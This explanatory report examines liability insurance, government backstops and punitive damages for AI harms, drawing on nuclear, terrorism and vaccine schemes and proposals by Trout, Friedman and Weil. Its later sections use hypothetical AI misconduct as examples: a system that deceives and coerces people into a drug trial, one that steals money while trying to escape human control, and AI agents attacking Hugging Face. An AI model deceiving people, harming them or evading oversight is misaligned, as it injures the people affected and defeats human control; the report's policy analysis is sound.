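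### What specialists sell, and what the developers have

A few insurers and start-ups sell explicit AI cover.

| Seller | What it covers | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI tool that performs worse than an agreed accuracy or error rate | Experts assess the tool first |
| Armilla | False output, poor performance and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | AI agents that meet its safety standard | Up to $50 million, with outside tests every quarter |
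| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | Aimed at medium and large firms |
| AXA XL | Tampered training data, missing usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for firms that develop or deploy their own generative models |

AXA XL's condition shows how the information problem narrows the market. A company with its own model can show an insurer how it trained and tested the model, but a much more typical customer, a company that uses ChatGPT, usually can't and may find cover harder to buy. The insurer CFC took a broader approach in June 2026 by adding explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy.

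These policies mostly protect businesses against ordinary failures and lawsuits. A $50 million policy would pay 0.5% of the damage from the $10 billion accident in the earlier examples.

The leading developers cannot buy nearly enough either. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That is 1.5% of the $20 billion that Trout's 2025 paper took as the limit on commercial insurance for a single company. OpenAI faces copyright suits from the New York Times and a group of authors, as well as the claims over suicides. The Financial Times described the claims against developers as worth billions. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which involved no physical injury, was five times OpenAI's reported cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay it from its own funds.

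Developers pass some of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees paid over the previous twelve months, with an exception for intellectual property claims. If a company pays $200,000 a year for a model that then causes it a $10 million loss, it can normally recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. Such terms leave the customer with the rest of the loss, which its own insurer may have recently excluded from coverage.

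### A price signal or a brake?

The withdrawal may be useful information. If insurers, who make their living from risk, won't cover an activity, perhaps companies should think twice about it. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write the exclusions and argues that without them insurers might refuse to cover some businesses at all. In cyber insurance, exclusions came first and separate policies later. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect the same for AI, and argued in May 2026 that worries about its insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted.

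An exclusion can even make a firm safer if the firm is rich enough to pay for the harm it causes. With full cover at a flat premium, the firm had no financial reason to take the $30 million precaution. Once the insurer excludes AI, the firm bears the loss itself, so it takes the precaution. A firm with only $2 billion would still not take it.

An exclusion is also a crude signal, because it applies equally to companies that test their AI agents and companies that don't, whereas an insurer can charge a lower premium to those that do. And an exclusion can't influence companies that haven't noticed it, and Kenneally thinks many haven't.

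CSIS fears that insurers' withdrawal will make the United States adopt AI too slowly. It argues that many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as effectively prohibited. (Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored the CSIS paper, which recommends such verification.) Slower adoption would be a benefit if the AI uses that companies gave up did more harm than good. But insurers are withdrawing partly because they lack data, so companies would give up harmless uses along with dangerous ones.

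The most certain effect of AI exclusions is that victims of small firms will get less compensation. Suppose a builder with $300,000 in assets relies on an AI calculation, a staircase collapses, and a court awards an injured visitor $1 million. An ordinary $1 million policy would pay the full award, but if the policy excludes AI, the visitor gets at most $300,000. Small firms are also the least willing to buy separate cover. In the Geneva Association's survey, fewer than 40% of firms with under 20 people would pay even 10% more for it, compared with over two-thirds of all firms, according to Carrier Management (2025). Rosanes adds that Trades Coverage found no standard product on the regulated market to replace the cover contractors had lost.

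Anat Lior, a law professor who advises an insurer, would rather see insurers adapt existing policies as they learn more. Regulators could at least require insurers to state whether each policy covers or excludes AI losses, as CSIS recommends. Lloyd's of London began requiring its insurers to do this for cyber losses in 2019. Some insurers would respond by excluding AI, but their customers would know they weren't covered.

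### Requiring cover that nobody will sell

Almost every major oil port requires tankers to have liability insurance. In 2012, American and European sanctions cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's exports then plummeted, according to CSIS. Because nobody would sell the required policy, the insurance requirement acted as a ban.

A law requiring every frontier AI developer to carry $2 billion of cover could stop development today if insurers refused to sell it. Some people would welcome the requirement because a developer would have to persuade an insurer that its model was safe before going ahead. But insurers could refuse to cover even a careful developer because of correlated losses and missing data.

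A legislature could make an insurance requirement easier to meet, but this would weaken it. It could let developers insure through captives, which are their own subsidiaries and add no outside money. It could also lower the required cover to what the market sells, but with $50 million of cover, halving a 1% risk would save a developer with few assets only about $250,000 a year. If the law required only "liability insurance", a policy that excluded AI might satisfy it.

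The remaining choices are to create a new insurer, such as the developer-owned mutual that Trout proposes, or to have the government take on part of the risk.

After the September 11 attacks cost them $32.5 billion, insurers quickly limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Banks often would not lend without it, so major construction projects stalled. Trout thinks an AI disaster could cause a similar withdrawal. A legislature that waited for such a disaster before making insurance compulsory might act just as insurers stopped selling it. Postponing a liability rule carries less of this risk, because the rule does not depend on insurers being willing to sell cover.

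### China asks its insurers to sell more

In March 2026, four Chinese government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, with AI among the priorities. They plan a national system of risk reserves to support specialised policies, starting in three regions that include Beijing and the Yangtze delta. The state-controlled insurer PICC had already begun a pilot policy for generative AI.

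CSIS contrasts this with American insurers' retreat from AI, noting that Chinese technology insurance premiums reportedly grew by about 44% in 2025, against 7.4% for the industry as a whole. But that figure includes all technology insurance and predates the guidelines. PICC's pilot pays when AI-generated content infringes someone's copyright, portrait rights or reputation. American specialists sell similar cover, but neither country's policies pay anywhere near what a catastrophe would require.

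If China made AI insurance compulsory and no insurer wanted to sell it, the government could press state-owned insurers such as PICC to offer it. That could get more victims paid. The effect on safety would depend on whether PICC charged careless companies more. But the guidelines aim to speed up the adoption of technology, and cheap cover for everyone would serve that aim better.

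## Who pays when losses exceed what companies and insurers can cover?

A bad accident involving AI or a nuclear plant could cost far more than any insurer will cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, several payers share the losses from an American nuclear accident in a fixed order. Some proposals for an AI backstop, a government promise to pay losses above what private insurers cover, copy this design.

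### A bill for every reactor

When a nuclear plant causes harm, a private insurer pays first. Each plant site must carry $500 million of liability cover, the most available on the market. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of companies. A site with one reactor pays an average premium of about $1.1 million a year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

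If a reactor accident does more than $500 million of harm to the public, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, wherever the accident happened. (One of the 95 no longer operates but still takes part.) The owners pay nothing in advance, but after such an accident they owe up to $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if that is not enough.

The two layers add up to about $16.3 billion for an accident at one reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The Act caps the industry's liability at that amount. Congress would have to approve any payment above the cap, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

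| Who pays | $300 million accident | $10 billion accident | $50 billion accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's private insurer | $300 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| The owners of all 95 reactors | Nothing | $9.5 billion ($100 million per reactor) | $15.8 billion ($165.9 million per reactor) |
| Whoever Congress decides, if anyone | Nothing | Nothing | $33.7 billion |

Victims of the $10 billion accident might wait years for their money. The Act limits each owner's payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year, so the owners could take just over four years to pay their $9.5 billion.

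The Act also makes claims easier to win. The plant's owner takes on all liability to the public, so victims don't have to work out whether a supplier was at fault. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must give up most of its legal defences. All ordinary insurance policies exclude nuclear accidents, as many now exclude AI, but victims can rely on the plant's own policy.

Reactors that generate less than 100 megawatts are exempt from the shared layer. They must carry between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, depending on their size and how many people live nearby, and the government covers further damage up to a total of $560 million. A size threshold makes some sense for reactors, because small ones contain less radioactive material, but it would make less sense for AI, since a small developer's model might help someone start as large a pandemic as a big developer's could.

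### Three Mile Island

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Private insurers had $140 million of cover available and were ready to pay people when the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't spend, and families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

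Other claims took much longer to resolve. The insurers settled a class action over residents' economic losses. The last of the litigation ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. In total, the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

Three Mile Island is good evidence that insurers can pay evacuees quickly. But no American nuclear accident has ever used up the first layer of insurance, so charging the owners of 95 reactors for someone else's accident remains untested.

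### Owners who inspect each other

A nuclear plant owner who might have to help pay for an accident at another owner's plant has a reason to care how that plant is run. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the industry supervises itself. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by the plants' operators, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Commentators Trout cites found the institute very effective. When one utility's managers ignored its warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

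This is good evidence that companies in a dangerous industry can police each other, but weaker evidence that shared liability makes them do so. The mutual insures owners against damage to their own plants, so they would want to prevent accidents even if they never had to pay for accidents at other companies' plants. Trout also credits peer pressure, the industry's fragile public reputation and the constant threat of regulation. AI developers share some of these motives, but they compete for the same customers, so they have more reason to keep safety knowledge to themselves.

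### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of Price-Anderson call its cap an unjustified subsidy because it protects owners from part of the cost of the worst accidents. In the $50 billion example, the cap saves the industry $33.7 billion. If each reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, that saving would be worth about $337,000 a year per reactor. At 1 in 10,000, it would be worth about $3.4 million, three times the average premium for a site with one reactor. The size of the subsidy is uncertain because nobody can estimate such small chances precisely.

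The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan shows that losses can exceed the cap. Three reactors released radiation, and the damage to the public has passed $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, because each of the three reactors would trigger its own round of payments.

The Act's supporters say that it gives victims a secure source of money. Trout adds that when the cap is well above what the responsible company owns, victims get more than they otherwise would. For example, if a company with $5 billion caused a $50 billion accident, victims would get $16.3 billion under the Act. Without it, they could collect only the company's $5 billion and whatever insurance it had chosen to buy.

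But this supports the shared layer rather than the cap. Congress could keep the shared payments and let victims sue the responsible owner for the rest. The nuclear industry says it can't build more American reactors without the liability limits, which suggests that the limits are worth a lot to it.

### Terrorism: pay first, collect later

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002, after the September 11 attacks. The Act requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover, and the government shares the losses without charging insurers in advance. Webel (2022), in *Terrorism Risk Insurance*, notes that people disagree about how much the shortage of terrorism cover before the Act had hurt the economy.

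According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026), the US government shares insurers' losses only if the Treasury Secretary certifies the attack as terrorism and the year's insured losses from terrorism exceed $200 million. Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20% of its yearly premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance, and the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that.

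Suppose an insurer with $2 billion of these premiums faces $1.4 billion of claims, and no other insurer is affected. It pays the first $400 million and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, for a total of $600 million. The government pays the other $800 million. It must then recover 140% of that, or $1.12 billion, through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies across the industry.

As insured losses rise above about $53 billion, the government has to recover a shrinking share of what it pays out, so taxpayers could pay for much of a very large attack. Neither the government nor insurers have to pay for losses above $100 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Policies may also exclude nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological attacks, in which case the government has no claims to share. A similar AI scheme would need to address these exclusions, because an engineered pandemic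 is one of the disasters people most fear from AI.

The Treasury has never certified an attack, so the scheme has paid nothing. Congress meant it to last three years but has extended it four times, and it now expires at the end of 2027. *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that the Senate voted on 28 September 2026 to extend it to 2034, but that its bill differed from one the House had passed in June.

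Congress has good reason to renew the terrorism insurance scheme well before it expires. When the scheme lapsed for 12 days around New Year 2015, exclusions that insurers had already filed with state regulators took effect automatically. Businesses lost their terrorism cover without notice, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office. American insurers have now filed AI exclusions with state regulators too, so an AI backstop that expired could leave a similar gap.

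### Seventy-five cents a dose

The American vaccine injury programme replaces most lawsuits with claims on a fund. People must apply to the programme before they can sue a manufacturer, according to the reference site PolicyRisk. Successful applicants receive their medical costs and lost wages, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, according to HRSA (2025), the federal agency that runs the programme. A vaccine against three diseases carries a tax of $2.25.

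If one manufacturer's vaccine injures ten people per million doses and a rival's injures two, both manufacturers pay the same tax per dose. The total tax rises with sales, so it may slightly discourage production, but it does not reward a manufacturer for making a safer vaccine. This would matter more for AI, because AI developers have many more choices than vaccine manufacturers about how to design, test and release their products.

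The programme covers a new vaccine only after Congress approves a tax on it and the health secretary adds it by regulation. An AI fund with that rule would not cover a new kind of system until the government acted, whereas liability applies to new technology automatically.

### How a rescue changes the firm's decision

A firm that expects a government rescue or subsidy after a disaster may take less care, a form of moral hazard that Trout calls "charity hazard".

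Suppose the firm in the $30 million example can pay for its $10 billion accident, but the government promises to pay everything above $2 billion. The government's expected cost is $80 million a year without the precaution and $40 million with it. Whether the firm takes the precaution depends on how the government charges for its promise.

| How the government charges | Firm's expected yearly cost without the precaution | Firm's expected yearly cost with it | What the firm does |
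|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | $20 million | $40 million | Leaves it out |
| Flat levy of $80 million | $100 million | $120 million | Leaves it out |
| Levy equal to the government's expected cost | $100 million | $80 million | Takes it |

With a free backstop, this rich firm acts like a firm that owns only $2 billion. The flat levy might lead it to close an operation worth less than $100 million a year, but only the risk-based levy leads it to take the precaution, because that levy falls when the risk falls.

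A risk-based levy can work even if it is only roughly accurate. The precaution saves the firm $10 million in its own expected payments and saves the government $40 million. An accurate levy would therefore fall by $40 million if the firm took the precaution, but any reduction above $20 million would make the precaution worthwhile for the firm. Michigan's petrol stations had fewer leaks after their owners began paying premiums based on the condition of their tanks.

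A government can also weaken a firm's incentive to take precautions without promising a rescue. If the firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the government would pay all losses above $2 billion, the precaution saves the firm an average of $30 million a year, which is exactly what it costs. If the firm thinks the chance is any higher, it skips the precaution. A government that would probably rescue a large AI developer would therefore do better to charge for the rescue in advance than to insist that it will never happen.

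Agreeing on a formula for the charge may be hard. In 2007 Congress required suppliers of nuclear equipment to fund America's contribution to an international accident scheme, and it left the formula to the Department of Energy, which was still writing it in February 2025. Suppliers had an obvious reason to argue over their shares, and AI developers would too.

Penalties are another way to encourage care when the government pays. The US government covers all the liability of the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities, but it can fine them for breaking safety rules, and their employees and directors can face criminal penalties for knowingly breaking those rules. This approach requires an agency that can detect violations before an accident.

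### One developer, one cap

In a 2024 paper, Trout proposes applying the nuclear model to frontier AI developers. The plan covers events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, so a breach that did $10 million of damage but nearly shut down a power grid might count. For these events, the developer would be strictly liable up to a cap, nobody else would be liable, and the developer would have to carry insurance.

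Developers would pay through their premiums, which would vary with risk if insurers could measure it. Trout expects insurers to pool their money because none could cover such losses alone. The pool would have no competitors that could benefit from its inspections and safety research.

Trout argues that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers cut back their activity rather than take more care. This assumes that they would run out of useful precautions. If some remained, each increase in a developer's potential loss would justify taking more of them.

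Even so, a $200 billion cap could strengthen incentives. In an earlier example, a developer with $100 billion to lose and a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm would spend at most $500 million a year to halve that chance. If it had to carry $200 billion of insurance, and its premium reflected the risk, it would spend up to $1 billion a year.

A $200 billion policy would be hard to find, since it is ten times the most commercial insurance that Trout thinks a single company can buy. The 2024 paper suggests that the government could reinsure or cover losses that private insurers can't. Most of the money might then come from the government, and the developer's incentive to reduce risk would depend on what the government charged for the coverage.

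Making only the developer liable would reduce legal costs and keep insurers from paying under several policies for one event. But a chemical company that let an AI agent run its valves without first testing the agent might owe nothing if it caused a catastrophe. Trout cites research suggesting that deployers can do less to prevent harm as systems become more autonomous. The chemical company would still decide, however, whether to connect the agent to its valves. The developer could set conditions in its contracts, but would have to check that thousands of customers followed them.

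### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier developer causes more harm than it can pay for, the other developers should have to cover the rest. The proposal is modeled on the system that American states use when an insurer fails, which requires other insurers to pay its customers' claims.

If the firm in the example owned only $2 billion, it would still skip the $30 million precaution. But the other developers would owe the remaining $8 billion after an accident, so the precaution would save them $40 million a year. They would therefore have a reason to pay for it themselves or press the firm to take it.

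Friedman expects developers to respond by sharing safety tools, agreeing on common practices and auditing one another. They might need an exemption from competition law to do this. Developers could also form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done even though they compete for clients.

Friedman suggests that rivals pay only after the responsible firm has spent everything it can, so that firms don't rely on each other. The responsible firm then has as much reason to be careful as it would without the scheme. But Friedman worries that bankruptcy could end useful safety work or let a less careful company buy the firm's technology. The law could instead make rivals pay sooner and treat their payments as loans that the firm has to repay.

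Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was. Friedman's formula might use the computing power behind a developer's models, their number of parameters and its revenue from AI. These mostly measure a developer's size, so running better safety tests would not lower its share. To reward care, the formula would need to include safety practices or test results, which someone would have to check. Friedman compares the formula to those the US government uses to charge banks for deposit insurance, which include measures of risk as well as size.

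Shared liability could also give developers a reason to protect one another, even when one has been careless. If one of them faced a $10 billion lawsuit, the others would gain if it won, so they might help it defend the case. They might also agree to keep fewer records. Independent audits and mandatory incident reports would make this harder.

If AI developers shared liability, a disaster large enough to bankrupt one of them could leave the others unable to pay too, because it could frighten investors away from all of them. Several AI developers depend on money from investors, whereas owners of nuclear plants sell electricity that people still need after an accident. Shared liability would therefore work better when a disaster bankrupts one developer but investors keep their confidence in the rest of the industry.

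### A federal layer held in reserve

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a three-layer backstop for AI, using figures from the July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and others. Private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million of losses from a catastrophe. An industry pool would pay the next part, up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and the federal government would pay after that. CSIS prefers this to the terrorism scheme, which the July report treats as a subsidy that has made people less careful.

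For the large reactors in Price-Anderson's shared layer, Congress has committed only to consider paying victims more than the cap. CSIS therefore overstates the commitment when it says that the government stands behind both private layers. An AI backstop that guaranteed the third layer would go further than Price-Anderson does.

The third layer, which taxpayers would cover, could be very large. According to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, the July report describes a scenario in which a severe AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses. If private cover paid $500 million and the pool paid $20 billion, taxpayers would owe the remaining $79.5 billion.

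If five developers shared the pool equally and, as under Price-Anderson, owed nothing more, a $100 billion disaster would cost the responsible developer at most $4.5 billion. That is its $4 billion share of the pool plus the $500 million of private cover. Halving a 1% annual chance of that disaster would be worth $500 million a year to society but at most $22.5 million to the developer. A developer with $1 billion would have more at stake under this scheme than without it, but one with $100 billion would have far less. Congress could preserve the richer developer's incentive by letting the government recover its payments from whoever caused the disaster.

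A government backstop can make firms less careful even if it never pays out. CSIS overlooks this when it argues that the backstop would cost nothing if private insurers turned out to be able to cover AI, since the government would then never have to pay. A risk-based charge would reduce this problem, but insurers and officials don't yet have the data to set one.

CSIS recommends first creating a national database of AI incidents and surveying which AI losses businesses can't insure. This data would help Congress decide whether a backstop is needed and how large it should be. Congress could also use it to set each developer's charge.

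Congress could draft the rules in the meantime, including which kinds of AI failure count, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. Vague wording can lead to long disputes, such as the one between the drug company Merck and its insurers over the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, which their policies excluded. About $1.4 billion was at stake, and the two sides did not settle until January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

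## Can developers be charged for a catastrophe that no court could compensate?

A government backstop can pay for losses that would bankrupt a developer and its insurers, but only if the government and some victims survive. The threat of damages does nothing to deter developers from risking a disaster that would destroy the courts, or human extinction, which would leave nobody to sue.

In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil gave an example of the bets this encourages. A company has a 50% chance of making $100 billion from a new system and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they decide which safety rules are worth their cost. At that rate, the lives of the eight billion people now alive are worth $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an average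 loss of $80 billion. The company's average gain is only $50 billion, so the bet is bad for the world even without counting future generations. The company's owners would die too, but their lives are a tiny part of the loss.

### Charging for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging developers for the risk of an uncompensable catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals that risk. The court would award ordinary damages for the accident, plus punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer had risked.

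The main example in Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and the drug makes them ill. The developer probably didn't know the system would do this, and could not have been sure that it would stop at one trial. Weil supposes that 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, and that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $2 billion. Split among the patients, this gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages, plus the $100,000 for their own harm.

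Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), gives a formula for S, the punitive damages owed to one plaintiff:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the system.
- CP is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and CT is the total harm that courts could compensate and that people would have expected the system to cause.
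- EP measures how far preventing the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of this measure across all the injuries.

If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. A patient deceived by the system would therefore receive more than one harmed by an arithmetic error, because a system that deceives people is more likely to cause a catastrophe. In the clinical trial, N is $2 billion, the injuries are all alike, and each patient suffers a hundredth of the harm, so S is $20 million.

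These figures are right only if the accident was certain to happen. If it had a 10% chance, the developer would pay $2 billion one time in ten, or $200 million on average, for a $2 billion risk. The formula corrects for this as long as CT is the harm expected beforehand, because CT would then be $1 million instead of $10 million and each patient would receive $200 million. Weil defines CT this way but then suggests using the harm the system actually did, which would bring the error back.

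### Fifty billion dollars an accident

Suppose a developer has a 0.01% chance each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. Suppose an accident revealing this risk has a 2% chance of happening each year. For the developer to pay $1 billion a year on average, courts must award $50 billion in punitive damages for each such accident.

That is well above the roughly $20 billion of insurance that a single company can buy. Alphabet or Microsoft could pay the rest itself, but a smaller developer could not, so the problem Weil set out to solve returns. Its severity depends on how often revealing accidents happen.

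| Yearly chance of a revealing accident | Revealing accidents per catastrophe | Punitive damages needed for each | Share that a developer with $20 billion could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | $10 billion | All |
| 5% | 500 | $20 billion | All |
| 2% | 200 | $50 billion | 40% |
| 0.1% | 10 | $1 trillion | 2% |

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil accepts this limit. If there are 1,000 "warning shots" for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but 10 warning shots would probably be too few. Weil told AXRP that policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, whereas his paper assumed that insurers could cover $1 trillion. He would have regulators start with a low figure for the largest insurable loss and raise it for any developer that managed to buy more coverage.

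The shortage of money also distorts which precautions are worth taking. The table shows how much the developer would save each year in expected punitive damages by taking each of three precautions.

| What the precaution halves | Saving if the developer can pay any award | Saving if it can pay at most $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of a catastrophe and of revealing accidents | $500 million | $200 million |
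| Only the chance of a catastrophe | $500 million | Nothing |
| Only the chance of revealing accidents | Nothing | $200 million |

A developer that can pay any award gains nothing by halving the frequency of accidents if the catastrophe remains as likely, because the formula then doubles the damages for each accident to $100 billion. But a developer with only $20 billion loses everything in any such accident, whether the award is $50 billion or $100 billion. It therefore saves money by having fewer accidents, but not by making only the catastrophe less likely.

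In comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that developers might eliminate warning shots without doing much to prevent catastrophes. He proposes giving EP heavy weight in the formula, so that damages are largest where preventing the accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk. This doesn't help with a developer that already owes more than it can pay.

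### Would a smaller accident come first?

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, worried that a very capable AI system would either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that some dangerous systems would be discovered. A system whose only goal is to finish its clinical trial may not try to avoid getting caught afterwards. Another might steal money from people while trying to escape human control, and then fail to escape. Weil also pointed out that liability can work without any such accidents, because the threat of damages can make developers who think accidents would probably happen careful enough to prevent them.

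The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026 supports Weil's view, at least for hacking. The agents did limited damage but showed that a similar system might do far more. But the attack provides little evidence about whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. A terrorist group with that kind of help might succeed at its first attempt, or fail without injuring anyone, so nobody could sue. Weil sees no strong reason to expect warning shots to be rare, but accepts that other policies may be necessary if they are.

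### What the jury would have to estimate

A jury would need a figure for a catastrophe that never happened. Weil suggests that experts test the AI system to estimate how likely it was to be capable of causing a particular catastrophe, and how likely it was to do so if it could. If both probabilities are 1%, the chance of that catastrophe is 0.01%, as in the $50 billion example. Adding up the expected harm from every route to catastrophe the experts examined would give a minimum for N, since they may have missed some.

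The jury would also have to set aside hindsight. An accident suggests that the system was more dangerous than people thought, but it also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, because the developer will probably withdraw it. Weil wants the jury to use the estimate of the risk that a reasonable developer would have made before the accident.

Experts could easily disagree about the risk of catastrophe by a factor of 100. In the example, a risk of 0.001% would justify charging the developer $5 billion per accident, and a risk of 0.1% would justify charging $500 billion. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of it, even if nobody states it. A jury would at least have seen how the system failed, unlike a regulator writing rules in advance.

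Weil told AXRP that juries need not be accurate as long as they don't consistently err in one direction. That is true only if developers can pay the highest awards. Suppose the correct award is $50 billion, but half of juries award $5 billion and the other half award $95 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $20 billion would pay either $5 billion or $20 billion, for an average of $12.5 billion.

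In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects such awards to vary so much that developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a fixed formula, in which damages would rise with the number of warning signs present from a set list. This would leave juries less discretion, but many warning signs are matters of degree, and Weil considers the formula fairly arbitrary. He would support writing a formula into statute if someone devised a better one.

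### The changes in law

Weil's plan requires strict liability, which courts could adopt by treating the training and release of unpredictable AI systems as abnormally dangerous. He considers this a modest step, but one that courts are unlikely to take without persuasion. Courts would also have to take a broad view of what a developer could foresee, because the exact way a system goes wrong will usually be a surprise.

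Punitive damages would require a much larger change in the law. American courts normally award them only if the defendant was malicious or reckless, and many developers whose systems cause harm will have been neither. Courts would have to drop that requirement and base the award on harm that did not occur. Weil thinks courts could not easily limit the change to AI, so he expects it to come from legislatures, if at all.

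The rules on compensation for death would also need to change. In almost every state, relatives can claim for their own losses when someone dies, but nobody can claim for what the life was worth to the person who died. Taken literally, this rule would put the damages for sudden, painless extinction at zero, since there would be no medical bills, suffering or bereaved relatives. Weil doubts that a court would go that far, but wants states to fix the rule because it undervalues deaths in general.

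A legislature could announce all this before the first accident, whereas a court can announce a rule only by deciding a case. Weil acknowledges that legislatures rarely make it easier to sue, but he hopes they will see his plan as a moderate option once they are seriously considering bans on powerful AI.

Punitive awards this large might be unconstitutional even if a statute authorized them. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a $145 million punitive award to a couple whose insurer had refused to settle a claim against them. Their ordinary damages were $1 million. The Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. It added that when ordinary damages are substantial, punitive damages might be limited to the same amount. The clinical trial award is 200 times the ordinary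 damages. If it were limited to nine times, the 100 patients would receive $90 million in total, which is 4.5% of the $2 billion in expected harm.

Other parts of the decision may be harder for Weil to overcome than the ratio. Utah's highest court had defended the award partly by arguing that State Farm would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. Weil reasons similarly when he multiplies damages to make up for harm that will never reach a court. The Supreme Court answered that the Utah court's argument had little to do with the harm the couple had suffered. It also said that courts may not use punitive damages to decide other people's hypothetical claims, and almost all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be people other than the plaintiff.

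The most helpful precedent for Weil is *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because TXO's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and the potential loss would have fallen on the company awarded the damages. Weil argues that a statute would at least give developers fair warning of the penalty, one of the Court's main concerns. A statute would not resolve the objection about other people's claims.

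Some states, including California and New York, also bar insurers from paying punitive damages, because a penalty loses much of its force if someone else pays it. In those states, a start-up that owed $50 billion in punitive damages could pay only from its own assets. Its insurer would have less reason to ask about catastrophic risks, because it would not have to cover those damages. A statute that created Weil's damages could let insurers cover them.

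### Accidents that nobody hears about

A developer that could face a $50 billion award has a strong reason to hide an accident so that its victims never learn whom to sue. Reporting laws help only if the penalty for breaking them is large enough, and California's S.B. 53 caps it at $1 million.

A developer could also pay victims for their silence. This matters less if the victims know what they could win in court, because a patient entitled to $20 million will not settle for much less, so the developer still pays. But Weil also suggests diverting part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. If the patient would keep only $2 million of the $20 million, a private settlement of $3 million would leave both the patient and the developer better off, and the fund would get nothing. To prevent this, the law would have to take the fund's share from settlements too.

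### Selling the risk to investors

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) presents Reti and Weil's proposal to raise money for AI disasters from outside the insurance industry. They want developers to issue catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a disaster specified in the bond occurs. Insurers already use such bonds to cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

The developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell the bonds and hold the investors' money in safe assets. Each year, the developer would pay the investors a return called a coupon. If a disaster met the bond's conditions, the entity would release some or all of the money for payouts. Otherwise, the investors would get it back when the bond ended. Because the money would already be set aside, victims could receive it even if the disaster bankrupted the developer.

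Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger for a payout:

- A court orders the developer to pay damages. This is accurate but slow.
- Something measurable happens, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources. This is fast, but the event may turn out to be harmless, or a real disaster may not meet the definition.
- Losses from AI across the whole industry pass a set total. Nobody then has to prove which developer was responsible, but a careful developer's bond could pay out because of a careless rival.

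They suggest combining these, for example by setting money aside when a measurable failure occurs and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

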